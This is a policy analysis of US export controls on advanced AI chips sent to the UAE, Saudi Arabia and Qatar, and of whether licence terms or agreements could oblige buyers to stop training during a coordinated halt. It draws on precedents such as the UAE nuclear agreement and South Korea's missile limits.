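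Reuters reported that the US-UAE technology framework would require both sides to make commitments on the security of the technology, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) refers to "joint commitments" and to a working group that would implement and monitor them. Officials from the two countries held a working group meeting on 26 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and agreed to deepen their exchanges on export controls and investment screening. A group like this would be a natural place to discuss a training halt, because it already brings together officials who deal with the chips.

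The framework legally binds the two countries only if they intended it to. The public summaries describe no penalty, court or procedure for settling disputes, which suggests that it is a political commitment. In practice, Washington can enforce it by slowing or stopping the supply of chips.

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed their AI partnership in November 2025, the same week that Commerce approved Humain's chips. The White House called it a memorandum of understanding, which governments often choose when they want to avoid legal obligations. Bloomberg's sources said that both the Saudi and the Emirati agreements include terms to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology to adversary nations. The Saudi government's other duties under the partnership are less clear, and Humain's licence conditions are probably the firmest Saudi obligation. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes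 the two partnerships as a way to tie Gulf digital infrastructure to American rather than Chinese technology. Officials with that aim had little reason to negotiate about training halts.

On 14 January 2026 the UAE also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on economic security and trusted supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. The published declaration creates no legal obligations. The initiative's membership could be more useful for a halt than the declaration's content, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make equipment and components that advanced chips depend on. If these countries supported a halt, a Gulf government that refused would have few other places to buy leading chips.

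Qatar accepted its terms in November 2026. The deal differs from the G42 and Humain approvals because the Qatari government is a party, and BIS will monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. Commerce has not released the agreement or explained how its requirements will reach QAI and the American data-centre operators. The most likely route is conditions in the licences BIS issues up to 2028. BIS has therefore probably not yet written the conditions for most of Qatar's chips, and it could add new conditions to later shipments more easily than change the terms for chips already in the UAE.

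### The Seoul commitments

The promise closest to a halt came from outside the chip deals. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, organised by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre that develops the Falcon language models, but not Humain or QAI, which did not yet exist.

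Each signatory promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, and agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

G42 published its framework that month. It identifies dangerous biological and cyber capabilities and sets levels of protection for models that approach them. If G42 cannot reach the necessary level of security, it is to pause further development of the model's capabilities. This is the only public promise by a Gulf recipient of American chips to stop training under some circumstances. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies, which did not include the Technology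 Innovation Institute.

G42's pause begins when G42 itself concludes that it cannot secure a dangerous model, whereas governments would decide when a coordinated halt began. If G42 believed its security was good enough, it could keep its Seoul promise and still train during a halt. The framework covers G42's own models but does not settle what its cloud customers may train on its chips. The commitments are voluntary, and nobody can sue a signatory that ignores them.

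The Seoul promise is still a useful precedent. G42 has accepted in principle that a developer should sometimes stop, and it has assigned staff to decide when. A halt clause could use the same internal procedure but give the decision to governments. That would be a much larger concession, because G42 would have to stop even when it considered its model safe.

### Why the licence terms are secret

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the US government to keep export licensing information confidential. The requirement covers applications, licences and related records, which are also exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. Applications reveal customers, quantities and technical details, and companies would be less candid with BIS if their competitors could read them. The Secretary of Commerce can release information if he decides that doing so is in the national interest. The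 requirement applies to the government, so a licence holder such as Microsoft can usually describe its own conditions.

In January 2026 Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged Commerce to publish the requirements for G42 and Humain. He argued that chipmakers and data-centre operators needed clear standards before they could invest at scale. Publication would also help governments negotiating a halt, which would otherwise have to rely on the US government's account of whether a secret licence required a Gulf company to stop training.

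Congressional committees can also make licensing information public. The Act gives the responsible committees access to it, and a committee may publish it after determining that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Admin Cleared 879,868 Nvidia, AMD AI Chips For China* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used this power to release records of applications by Nvidia and AMD to sell chips to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) credits the decision to the chairman. However, RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) reports that the records contain a determination by the committee, and that determination made the release lawful.

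The records, which cover December 2025 to May 2026, show that the companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved about 880,000. They also identify the buyers. According to the committee, the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application. The records list the approved orders as not shipped, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions.

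The committee could use the same power for the Gulf licences, but it would need a majority that considered secrecy harmful. The China release had an obvious political motive, since the buyers included companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. G42 and Humain have attracted less hostility since 2025. A dispute over chips being diverted from the Gulf could quickly change that, and would probably lead to their licence conditions becoming public.

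The table sets out who made each promise, who can enforce it and how much the public can see.

| Promise | Made by | Made to | Who can enforce it | Binding in law? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (2024) | Microsoft and G42 | Each other, with assurances to the US and UAE governments | Microsoft, against G42, by arbitration in London | Yes, as a contract | Partial descriptions |
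| Conditions in Microsoft's UAE licences (2024 and 2025) | Microsoft | US government | BIS | Yes | Some 2024 conditions, through anonymous sources |
| Security and reporting requirements (2025) | G42 and Humain | US government | BIS | Yes, where they are licence conditions; G42's may have lapsed | No |
| Regulated Technology Environment | G42 and other approved Emirati organisations | US and UAE governments | Both governments, through oversight | Unclear | Descriptions only |
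| Common Operating Picture | G42 | US government | Nobody | No, voluntary | Descriptions only |
| US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership (2025) | US and UAE governments | Each other | No known procedure | Probably not | Summaries |
| US–Saudi AI partnership (2025) | US and Saudi governments | Each other | No known procedure | Probably not | Outline only |
| Pax Silica declaration (2026) | UAE government | Other signatories | Nobody | No | Yes |
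| Qatari chip deal (2026) | Qatari government | US government | BIS | Unclear; licence conditions would be | Summary |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | G42, Technology Innovation Institute and other companies | The public | Nobody | No, voluntary | Yes |

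## Which US rules still apply once the chips are installed?

American export rules still apply to a chip after it reaches a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods made in the United States wherever they are. They also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including most of Nvidia's, which a Taiwanese company manufactures. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the worldwide reach of this provision when it rewrote its chip rules in November 2026. So a Gulf company may need a new licence to resell its chips or ship them to another country.

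Washington has a harder time controlling what happens to chips that stay where they are. BIS can attach conditions to the licence under which the chips arrived, or apply an end-use control, which requires a licence for particular uses of an item. The largest buyers in the UAE no longer need a licence, so for them only the end-use controls remain. Those controls target China and other countries under a US arms embargo and don't limit how large a model an Emirati or Saudi company may train for itself.

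### Whom a licence condition binds

If Nvidia holds the licence for chips going to Humain, BIS can assign some of the conditions to Humain, which then has its own duty under American law to meet them. Humain's customers have no such duty because they are not parties to the licence, so Humain has to put any restrictions on them into its rental contracts and check that they comply.

BIS's power to revise, suspend or revoke a licence is strongest before delivery, when it can stop a shipment at any stage or order the return of one already on its way. After delivery, revocation would block the rest of an order, but nothing in part 750 obliges a recipient to send back or switch off the chips it already has.

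It is less clear whether BIS could revise a licence to put a new duty on chips already delivered. The wording is broad enough to allow it, but the recipient could argue that it accepted the chips on other terms and no longer needs the licence. BIS would have a stronger legal basis for attaching a new duty to the next shipment.

### The July 2026 exemption for the UAE

On 10 July 2026, BIS began to let certain recipients in the UAE buy advanced AI chips without a licence. The list, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, covers UAE government agencies (including the armed forces), G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, and eight US companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, whose builders are also on the list.

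The exemption applies only when the company receiving the chips and every end user are approved. State-owned corporations and government contractors don't qualify just because of their ties to the government. Neither the Abu Dhabi company Aleria nor MGX, a state-backed Emirati company that invests in AI, was on the July list, although BIS said it intended to review MGX's licence applications favourably. If G42 sold chips to either company, the sale would need a licence.

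BIS has not settled when a cloud customer counts as an end user. If everyone who rented time on a chip counted as one, G42 could serve only other approved entities without a licence. In November 2026 BIS described a customer that takes more than half of a data centre's computing power as the centre's "primary" remote end user, but it was interpreting a different provision. By the same reasoning, the licence requirement might return if an unapproved Emirati company rented most of a G42 site's computing power.

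BIS can't set licence conditions where it issues no licence. Older conditions, including G42's, may also have lapsed. Microsoft is now an approved entity too, so the reported ban on training models for people from arms-embargoed countries at its UAE site has probably ended. Microsoft's contract with G42 still contains security duties that don't depend on a licence.

The approval of G42 and Core42 ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The approvals of the government agencies and the US companies have no end date. BIS wrote that if the two Emirati companies fail "to become U.S. companies" by that day, they will have to apply to keep their status. It did not explain what becoming a US company would involve. If G42 moved its legal home to the United States, American law would apply to it far more directly than it does to a company based in Abu Dhabi.

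Applicants seek renewal by requesting an advisory opinion, which is normally a written answer from BIS about how the regulations apply to a particular case. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS then has five days to notify the applicant. To be sure of an answer before 6 April, G42 would have to apply by about 1 March. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can review any ordinary licence application, have no formal role in this decision.

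The Secretary also decides whether an approval covers advanced AI chips, a wider range of sensitive goods, or both. The July rule doesn't provide for conditions on an approval. Officials could still ask G42 for assurances before renewing its approval, and G42 would have a strong reason to give them.

BIS can change the list quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts rules made under it from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before taking effect. BIS used this exemption in July and could use it again to remove a company from the list. The company would then need a licence for its next delivery and for any resale of its chips, but removal alone would not restrict how it used the chips it already had.

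### Saudi Arabia and Qatar still need licences

Saudi Arabia and Qatar remain in Country Group D:4, which the UAE left in July. Since November 2026 the basic licence requirement has covered groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with separate treatment for the UAE, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS must therefore license the chips that go to Humain and QAI, and it can attach conditions to each licence. American companies with data centres in Saudi Arabia or Qatar need licences too, because the requirement depends on the destination.

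This position could change. BIS removed the UAE from D:4 in a single rule, citing the country's own export controls and its military partnership with Washington. Saudi Arabia could ask for the same treatment, and the conditions in Humain's licences could then lapse.

| Recipient | Licence needed for new chips? | New licence conditions possible? | What could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No | No | BIS amends the list |
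| G42 and Core42 | No | No | Approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it |
| Eight US companies in the UAE | No | No | BIS amends the list |
| Other companies in the UAE, such as MGX | Yes | Yes | BIS adds the company to the list |
| Humain and all other recipients in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | BIS reclassifies Saudi Arabia |
| QAI and all other recipients in Qatar | Yes | Yes | BIS reclassifies Qatar |

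### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). The requirement did not cover rented computing power, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of advanced chips.

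BIS responded with a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. No licence exception is available, and BIS reviews applications case by case. The one exclusion is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, and the supplier must report these to BIS.

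Where a chip can work at several bit lengths, the regulations calculate its TPP with the one that gives the highest result. The B300, which is the processor inside Nvidia's GB300 systems, has a TPP of about 54,000, by National Law Review's estimate, compared with about 16,000 for an H100. The limit in GB300s is therefore:

12,000,000 / 54,000 ≈ 222 chips

Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so three racks stay just below the limit and a fourth exceeds it. The 35,000 GB300s that Commerce approved for Humain are about 157 times the limit. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 222 GB300s would finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 52 days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than 14 years. The control therefore keeps restricted companies from training the largest models in the Gulf, but still lets them train small ones there.

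The limit applies to the speed of the chips that a customer can use, not to the total computation. As BIS has worded it, a Chinese company that rented 300 GB300s for one day would take a data centre over the limit, but one that rented 200 for two years would not, even though it would get almost 500 times as much computation. Proposals for a halt set thresholds in total FLOP, so an operator that measured only what section 744.24 requires would not know whether a customer had crossed a halt's threshold.

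BIS adds up the computing power that restricted companies receive across "linked data centers", whether the links are physical or digital, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several linked sites. If the UAE replaces its single campus with a network of sites, the network could count as one data centre. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that BIS has not made clear whether operators must also add up the access of separate restricted customers. If they don't have to, ten Chinese companies could each rent 200 GB300s from the same site.

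The control also reaches indirect customers. A data centre in Riyadh might rent its chips to a Saudi company that trains a model for a Chinese one. According to Holland & Knight, BIS treats this as giving the Chinese company access, and does the same if the Saudi company only helps with the training or supplies the finished model. So the operator needs to know who its customers are and what they are doing, including whether they are training a model and who will receive it.

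Suppliers have to collect much of this information. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. BIS expects the supplier to obtain evidence that the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't provide this evidence, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

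Section 744.24 continues to apply after the chips are installed. Suppose G42 installs chips lawfully, serves only Emirati customers for a year and then rents 300 GB300s to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", a term in the EAR for certain transactions within one foreign country. G42 would need a licence before making the change, even though the chips had not moved. The duty falls on whoever holds the chips, including a company that had no part in importing them.

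According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient that the restricted use would require one and that the company making the change must obtain it. Licence-free buyers in the UAE should therefore have received this notice, the closest thing they still have to a written licence condition, with each delivery since 19 November 2026.

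Data centres that already served restricted companies got 90 days. Those that provide a "significant volume" of computing power and want to continue must have a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, an application still pending on that date would not be enough. BIS did not define "significant volume" in this provision, but WilmerHale infers in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that it means the 12 million TPP limit.

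The control covers recipients that no longer need a licence to buy chips. In the July rule, BIS wrote that approval does not override the licence requirements in part 744 of the EAR, which includes section 744.24. WilmerHale adds that the rule has no exception for data centres that US companies operate. G42, a UAE ministry and Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary must therefore ask BIS before they give a restricted company more than 12 million TPP. But they can train a model of any size for themselves or for another Emirati customer without asking.

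### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS used to advise that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user. Many companies relied on this advice. BIS lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access to chips, and WilmerHale reads this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. Congress has not passed the bill, and the firm doubts that existing law clearly supports every part of the November rule.

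The preamble to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls". BIS reasons that restricted companies already can't obtain the chips without a licence, so they shouldn't be able to get the same computing power over a network. It argues that they could use that power to train models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

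BIS can also argue from the wording of its regulations that it is still regulating goods. Section 744.24 formally requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer a chip, not to provide a service, and the EAR already defined a transfer within a foreign country as a change in the item's end use or end user. On this view, a data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer has changed the end use of its chips.

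BIS has a stronger case for blocking new shipments than for restricting chips that are already installed. It has long refused exports because of what the buyer intended to do, and a data centre's plan to serve a Chinese developer is a similar reason. After installation, the chips stay in the same building with the same operator, who rents them out as before. The operator could argue that only its clients have changed, and that BIS once held that a cloud client receives nothing the EAR cover. BIS could reply that who the user is has always mattered in export control, and it isn't clear which side would win.

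BIS also now interprets the 2023 requirement as having always covered cases where a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. National Law Review describes this as a retroactive ban, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions "contestable". If BIS penalised a company for a 2024 rental, the earlier advice would give the company a good defence.

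In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale sees as evidence of a split between agencies. The rule is also interim. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

A court may not decide the question soon. The 2018 Act shields BIS's rules from most ordinary routes to judicial review, so a challenge might arise only when a company contests a penalty. Companies that depend on American chips also have little reason to bring one. Gulf recipients will probably comply with section 744.24 whether or not BIS had the authority to issue it. If a court rejected the part about installed chips, the US would lose its only rule that requires an approved Emirati company to seek permission when it changes who uses its chips remotely.

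### Two withdrawn schemes with published terms

BIS has twice published general terms on which foreign data centres could buy advanced AI chips. These terms are useful because those of the Gulf licences are secret. In autumn 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme to data centres. The programme lets a foreign company that has passed a review receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

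To qualify for the programme, a data centre had to describe its physical and computer security, its suppliers and its customers, and accept on-site reviews by US officials. After approval, it had to keep records and report regularly on the chips it had received. US officials could also seek assurances from the host government about the security of the technology. These terms governed who could use the data centre and how it protected the chips, but they did not limit the size of a training run. Inspectors could presumably also have asked what the chips were computing, but the programme did not require the operator to stop a computation.

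The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was far more ambitious. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), officials were to consider the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security requirements the recipient had agreed to.

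The rule also capped the computing power each country could acquire from 2025 to 2027 at 790 million TPP, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS could up to double a country's allocation if its government committed to protecting the chips in line with US national security interests. Close allies were exempt from the allocations, and companies with a new national validated end-user status had their own TPP limits.

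At 54,000 TPP per chip, the basic allocation would have covered about 14,600 GB300s, and the doubled one about 29,300. Humain's November 2025 approval alone was for 35,000 GB300s. If all 300,000 chips in the Qatari deal were GB300s, they would be about ten times the doubled allocation. The comparison isn't exact, because some large buyers could have obtained chips through validated end-user status. Still, Washington now offers much more computing power than the allocations did, in exchange for promises whose details it keeps secret.

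Like the 2024 programme, the Diffusion Rule did not directly limit the size of a training run. It did control the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but only for closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. A related provision extended US jurisdiction to weights that companies produced abroad with controlled chips. G42 could have trained a closed model of that size in Abu Dhabi without asking the US government, but it would probably have needed a licence to send the weights to a customer in Riyadh.

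In May 2025, just before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it, and Holland & Knight lists the control on model weights, the related provision on foreign production and the data-centre validated end-user programme among the parts removed. No US export control now applies to a model based on how much computation was used to train it.

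## Have earlier supply agreements limited what a buyer may do later?

The United States has several times supplied sensitive technology on condition that the buyer give up some later activity, including activity that uses no American goods. In 2009 the UAE agreed not to make its own nuclear fuel, and South Korea limited its own missiles for 42 years. Both governments knew what they were giving up when they agreed. But under a halt clause, a Gulf buyer would promise to obey a limit that governments might not define until years after the chips arrived.

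American officials also tried to settle a buyer's duties after the main deal when selling fighter jets to the UAE, which stepped back from the purchase. They have also changed the terms for foreign-owned chip factories that were already running, and the owners, Samsung and SK Hynix, had no formal say in the change.

### The UAE's promise not to make nuclear fuel

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act sets nine conditions that a country must accept before major nuclear trade with the United States, including international inspections and American consent before the country passes material to anyone else. The UAE's "123 agreement" entered into force on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009), and runs for 30 years. It covers reactors, components, fuel and technical information. A South Korean company led construction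 of the UAE's Barakah power plant, but the project still needed the agreement because the reactor design draws on American technology. The United States also promised to take feasible steps to ensure a reliable supply of fuel.

In return, the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Both processes can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Article 6 of the agreement, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), requires American consent to enrich or reprocess material that came from the United States or passed through American equipment. Article 7 forbids the UAE to possess any enrichment or reprocessing facility on its territory, whoever supplied it.

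The UAE had already adopted this policy in a 2008 white paper, which renounced domestic enrichment and reprocessing in favour of imported fuel. The two governments signed a first version of the agreement in January 2009, then revised it, mainly to add the explicit ban, and signed again in May. President Obama told Congress that Article 7 would turn the policy into a legal obligation, the first of its kind in an American nuclear agreement. G42's Seoul promise to pause could become a legal obligation in the same way, though it is less definite than the white paper, which specified what the UAE would give up.

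Under Article 13, the United States may stop cooperating, terminate the agreement with 90 days' written notice, and require the UAE to return material, equipment and components, as well as any plutonium or other fissionable material produced with them. The main grounds are a material violation of the articles on storage, enrichment, sensitive facilities, physical protection, military use or inspections, and a breach of the UAE's inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States would have the same rights if the UAE detonated a nuclear device. It would have to pay fair market value for whatever it took back. It must also consider whether a violation was deliberate, and normally give the UAE a chance to correct one that wasn't.

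An annex called the Agreed Minute gives the US government a power it can use even if the UAE hasn't violated the agreement. If the US government considers that "exceptional circumstances of concern from a nonproliferation standpoint" require it, it can have fissionable material covered by the agreement moved out of the UAE, either to the United States or to a third country that both governments accept. It pays fair market value if it takes the material itself. The UAE can't block the removal by refusing to agree on the practical arrangements.

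These provisions would partly carry over to AI chips. Returning chips would be easier than returning a reactor, since 35,000 GB300s fill only about 490 racks. The cost to Washington of paying for them might also fall each year, as newer chips reduce the value of older ones. But the right of return applies to violations, and training a large model during a halt would be a violation only if the recipient's agreement already forbade it.

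The agreement's duration provision, Article 17, would be at least as useful. It keeps the main restrictions in force after the agreement ends, for as long as any supplied material or equipment they cover remains in the UAE. A similar provision in a chip agreement would prevent the buyer's duties from lapsing as G42's licence conditions may have. A halt clause would need such a provision if governments might declare the halt several years after delivery.

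The ban on facilities would be harder to copy in a chip agreement. Enrichment takes place in specialised plants, so a government can renounce it and still run reactors. Data centres use the same chips to train models and to run them, so a ban on training equipment would amount to a ban on the chips. A chip agreement would have to restrict training itself, and probably only above a certain size. The UAE also gave up a capability it had neither built nor planned to build, while Gulf organisations such as the Technology Innovation Institute already train models.

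### Does the Saudi nuclear agreement let the UAE reopen its terms?

The UAE worried that a neighbour might later get a better deal. In the Agreed Minute, the United States confirmed that its terms for the UAE would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gave any other state in the Middle East without nuclear weapons. If another such state gets better terms, the UAE can ask for full details, as far as American law and the US agreement with that state allow. It can then ask the United States to consult about amending the UAE's agreement to restore equal terms.

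The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium, raised the issue but did not settle it. American lawmakers asked the Obama administration whether any partner now wanted to change its own obligations. Dawn reported that the head of the agency that manages US nuclear weapons told a House subcommittee he knew of no Emirati request. The UAE might have struggled to invoke the minute anyway, since the Iran deal restricted a nuclear programme and was arguably not the kind of cooperation agreement the minute covers.

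The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) announced the Saudi agreement on 22 July 2026, together with a separate agreement on inspections. The administration sent both to Congress on 24 August, according to *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that opposes the terms. Unless Congress blocks it, the nuclear cooperation agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous session. On 3 December 2026, AGSI, a think tank on the Gulf states, wrote in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) that it expected this to happen later that month. It added that the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, could still make the agreement hard to carry out.

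The Saudi terms are looser than the UAE's in two ways. Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement to at most 5 per cent uranium-235 if it and the United States agree in writing after a two-year joint study. A further study could raise the limit to 20 per cent. Saudi Arabia also doesn't have to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear activity, whereas the UAE had to bring its protocol into force before the United States would license any nuclear exports to it. The Saudi inspection agreement covers only the sites where Saudi Arabia and the United States cooperate.

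Once the Saudi agreement is in force, the UAE will very probably be able to invoke the minute. A term that leaves enrichment open to later consent is more favourable than a ban, and the difference over inspections doesn't depend on any future decision. Washington could argue that it hasn't given Saudi Arabia anything better yet. NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) cites an administration memo saying that the agreement provides a legal route to cooperation on making fuel but doesn't oblige the United States to transfer the technology. This argument is weak, because the minute compares the terms and conditions of the agreements, not what each country has received.

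The clause gives the UAE a right to information and consultation, which is more limited than some accounts suggest. Nour Eid, a researcher on nuclear policy in the Middle East, described it to DW as a right to renegotiate, and the Arms Control Association uses similar language. However, Article 14 allows amendments only if both governments agree, so the enrichment ban would remain in force until they agreed to change it. Washington might also refuse to share some details of the Saudi agreement, because two of its side letters are classified.

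President Trump has added a condition that isn't in the Saudi text. The day after the announcement, according to Fortune (2026), he made the deal contingent on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements in which the UAE and Bahrain recognised Israel. His administration submitted the text to Congress without the condition, but White House officials say he still holds to it. AGSI notes that Saudi officials have avoided disputing the point in public. Washington can act on such a demand because it keeps control over what it supplies, whatever the agreement permits.

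Suppose the UAE accepted a halt clause in a chip deal that also guaranteed it equal terms with other buyers. If Qatar later bought chips without a halt clause, the UAE would have grounds to ask for its own to be removed. That would put pressure on Washington to include a halt clause in every Gulf deal or in none. Current terms are unequal, since G42 can buy without a licence until April 2027 while Humain needs one for each order.

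### South Korea's limits on its own missiles

In 1979 South Korea agreed to limit the range of its ballistic missiles to 180 kilometres and their payload to 500 kilograms in return for American technology to develop missiles, according to Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021). The limits covered missiles that South Korea built itself. Washington was wary of a South Korean nuclear weapons programme and wanted to keep the country's missiles too small to carry a nuclear warhead, as the Arms Control Association's *Biden and Moon Discuss North Korea* explains.

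The two governments loosened the limits four times and then ended them. The table is based on Open Nuclear Network's *Termination of the Revised ROK Missile Guidelines*, except for the 2020 change, which comes from other sources.

| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | South Korea gets American missile technology |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | South Korea joins an international missile export regime |
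| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg | |
| 2017 | 800 km | No limit | |
| 2020 | 800 km | No limit | Limits on solid-fuel space rockets end |
| 2021 | No limit | No limit | Guidelines end |

Accounts of the guidelines differ on some details. The Arms Control Association gives the original range as 150 kilometres, and Defense News dates the first revision to 1997. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) reports that the guidelines began as a classified understanding, which may explain some of the confusion. The conditions in the Gulf chip licences are also secret, so outsiders may one day have the same trouble establishing what Humain agreed to in 2025.

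North Korea's weapons drove most of the changes to the guidelines. The 2012 limit of 800 kilometres allowed South Korean missiles to reach all of North Korea from the southern city of Daegu. The payload limit was removed after North Korea's sixth nuclear test in 2017. *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* (Kim, 2021) reports that Presidents Biden and Moon announced the end of the guidelines on 21 May 2021, a step South Korea had long wanted.

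The South Korean missile guidelines are the closest of the four cases to a limit on training, because they set a numerical limit on the buyer's own programme, as a FLOP threshold could. South Korea's experience also suggests that such limits need revising, and that a buyer will keep asking for higher ones as its rivals advance. Every revision after 1979 gave South Korea more freedom, whereas governments declaring a training halt would be asking Gulf buyers to give up freedom they already had.

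The limits also restricted activities that Washington had less reason to fear. South Korea couldn't freely develop solid-fuel space rockets until 2020, because they have much in common with missiles. The Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?* presents this as having unjustifiably held back the country's space programme. A training limit based only on FLOP could similarly restrict weather models or drug research.

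South Korea joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict exports of missiles and their parts, in 2001. It did so as a condition of its revised missile guidelines with the United States, according to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*. The United States used a bilateral bargain to bring a buyer into a multilateral arrangement, as a halt clause would. But the regime already existed, so South Korea could read its rules before joining. South Korea also had a defence treaty with the United States and hosted American troops, which gave it reasons to cooperate well beyond missile technology.

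### The F-35 sale that the UAE suspended

In November 2020, shortly after the UAE recognised Israel, the US State Department told Congress that it planned to sell the UAE up to 50 F-35 fighter jets, up to 18 armed drones and a large quantity of munitions, worth about $23 billion in total. The UAE signed on 20 January 2021, Trump's last day in office. The Biden administration paused the sale for a review and said in April that it would go ahead.

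After the agreement was signed, American officials said they still needed a clear understanding of the UAE's obligations before, during and after delivery. They worried that Huawei equipment in the UAE's telecoms networks could help China collect information about the jets. American law also requires Washington to preserve Israel's military advantage over its neighbours, so officials had to consider how and where the UAE might use the jets.

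In December 2021 an Emirati official said the UAE would suspend the talks, citing technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and a cost-benefit analysis. He said they might resume later. Eleven days earlier the UAE had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France.

The case suggests that a Gulf government will resist restrictions on how it uses what it buys, especially if the supplier keeps adding new ones. It doesn't prove this, because the official also mentioned cost, and the UAE may have suspended the talks in the hope of getting better terms. The UAE also had an alternative in the French Rafale, though that is an older design without the F-35's stealth. Buyers of leading AI chips have fewer alternatives, so a Gulf government may have less bargaining power over a halt.

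In 2021 the UAE would not accept American demands about Huawei in its national telecoms networks, but G42 later agreed to remove Huawei hardware and stop buying Chinese equipment to gain access to American chips. This was a defined task for one company, which could estimate the cost. A halt clause covering state bodies such as the Technology Innovation Institute would be more like the F-35 restrictions, because it would limit what the Emirati state could do with its own equipment.

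### The approvals that BIS withdrew from Samsung and SK Hynix

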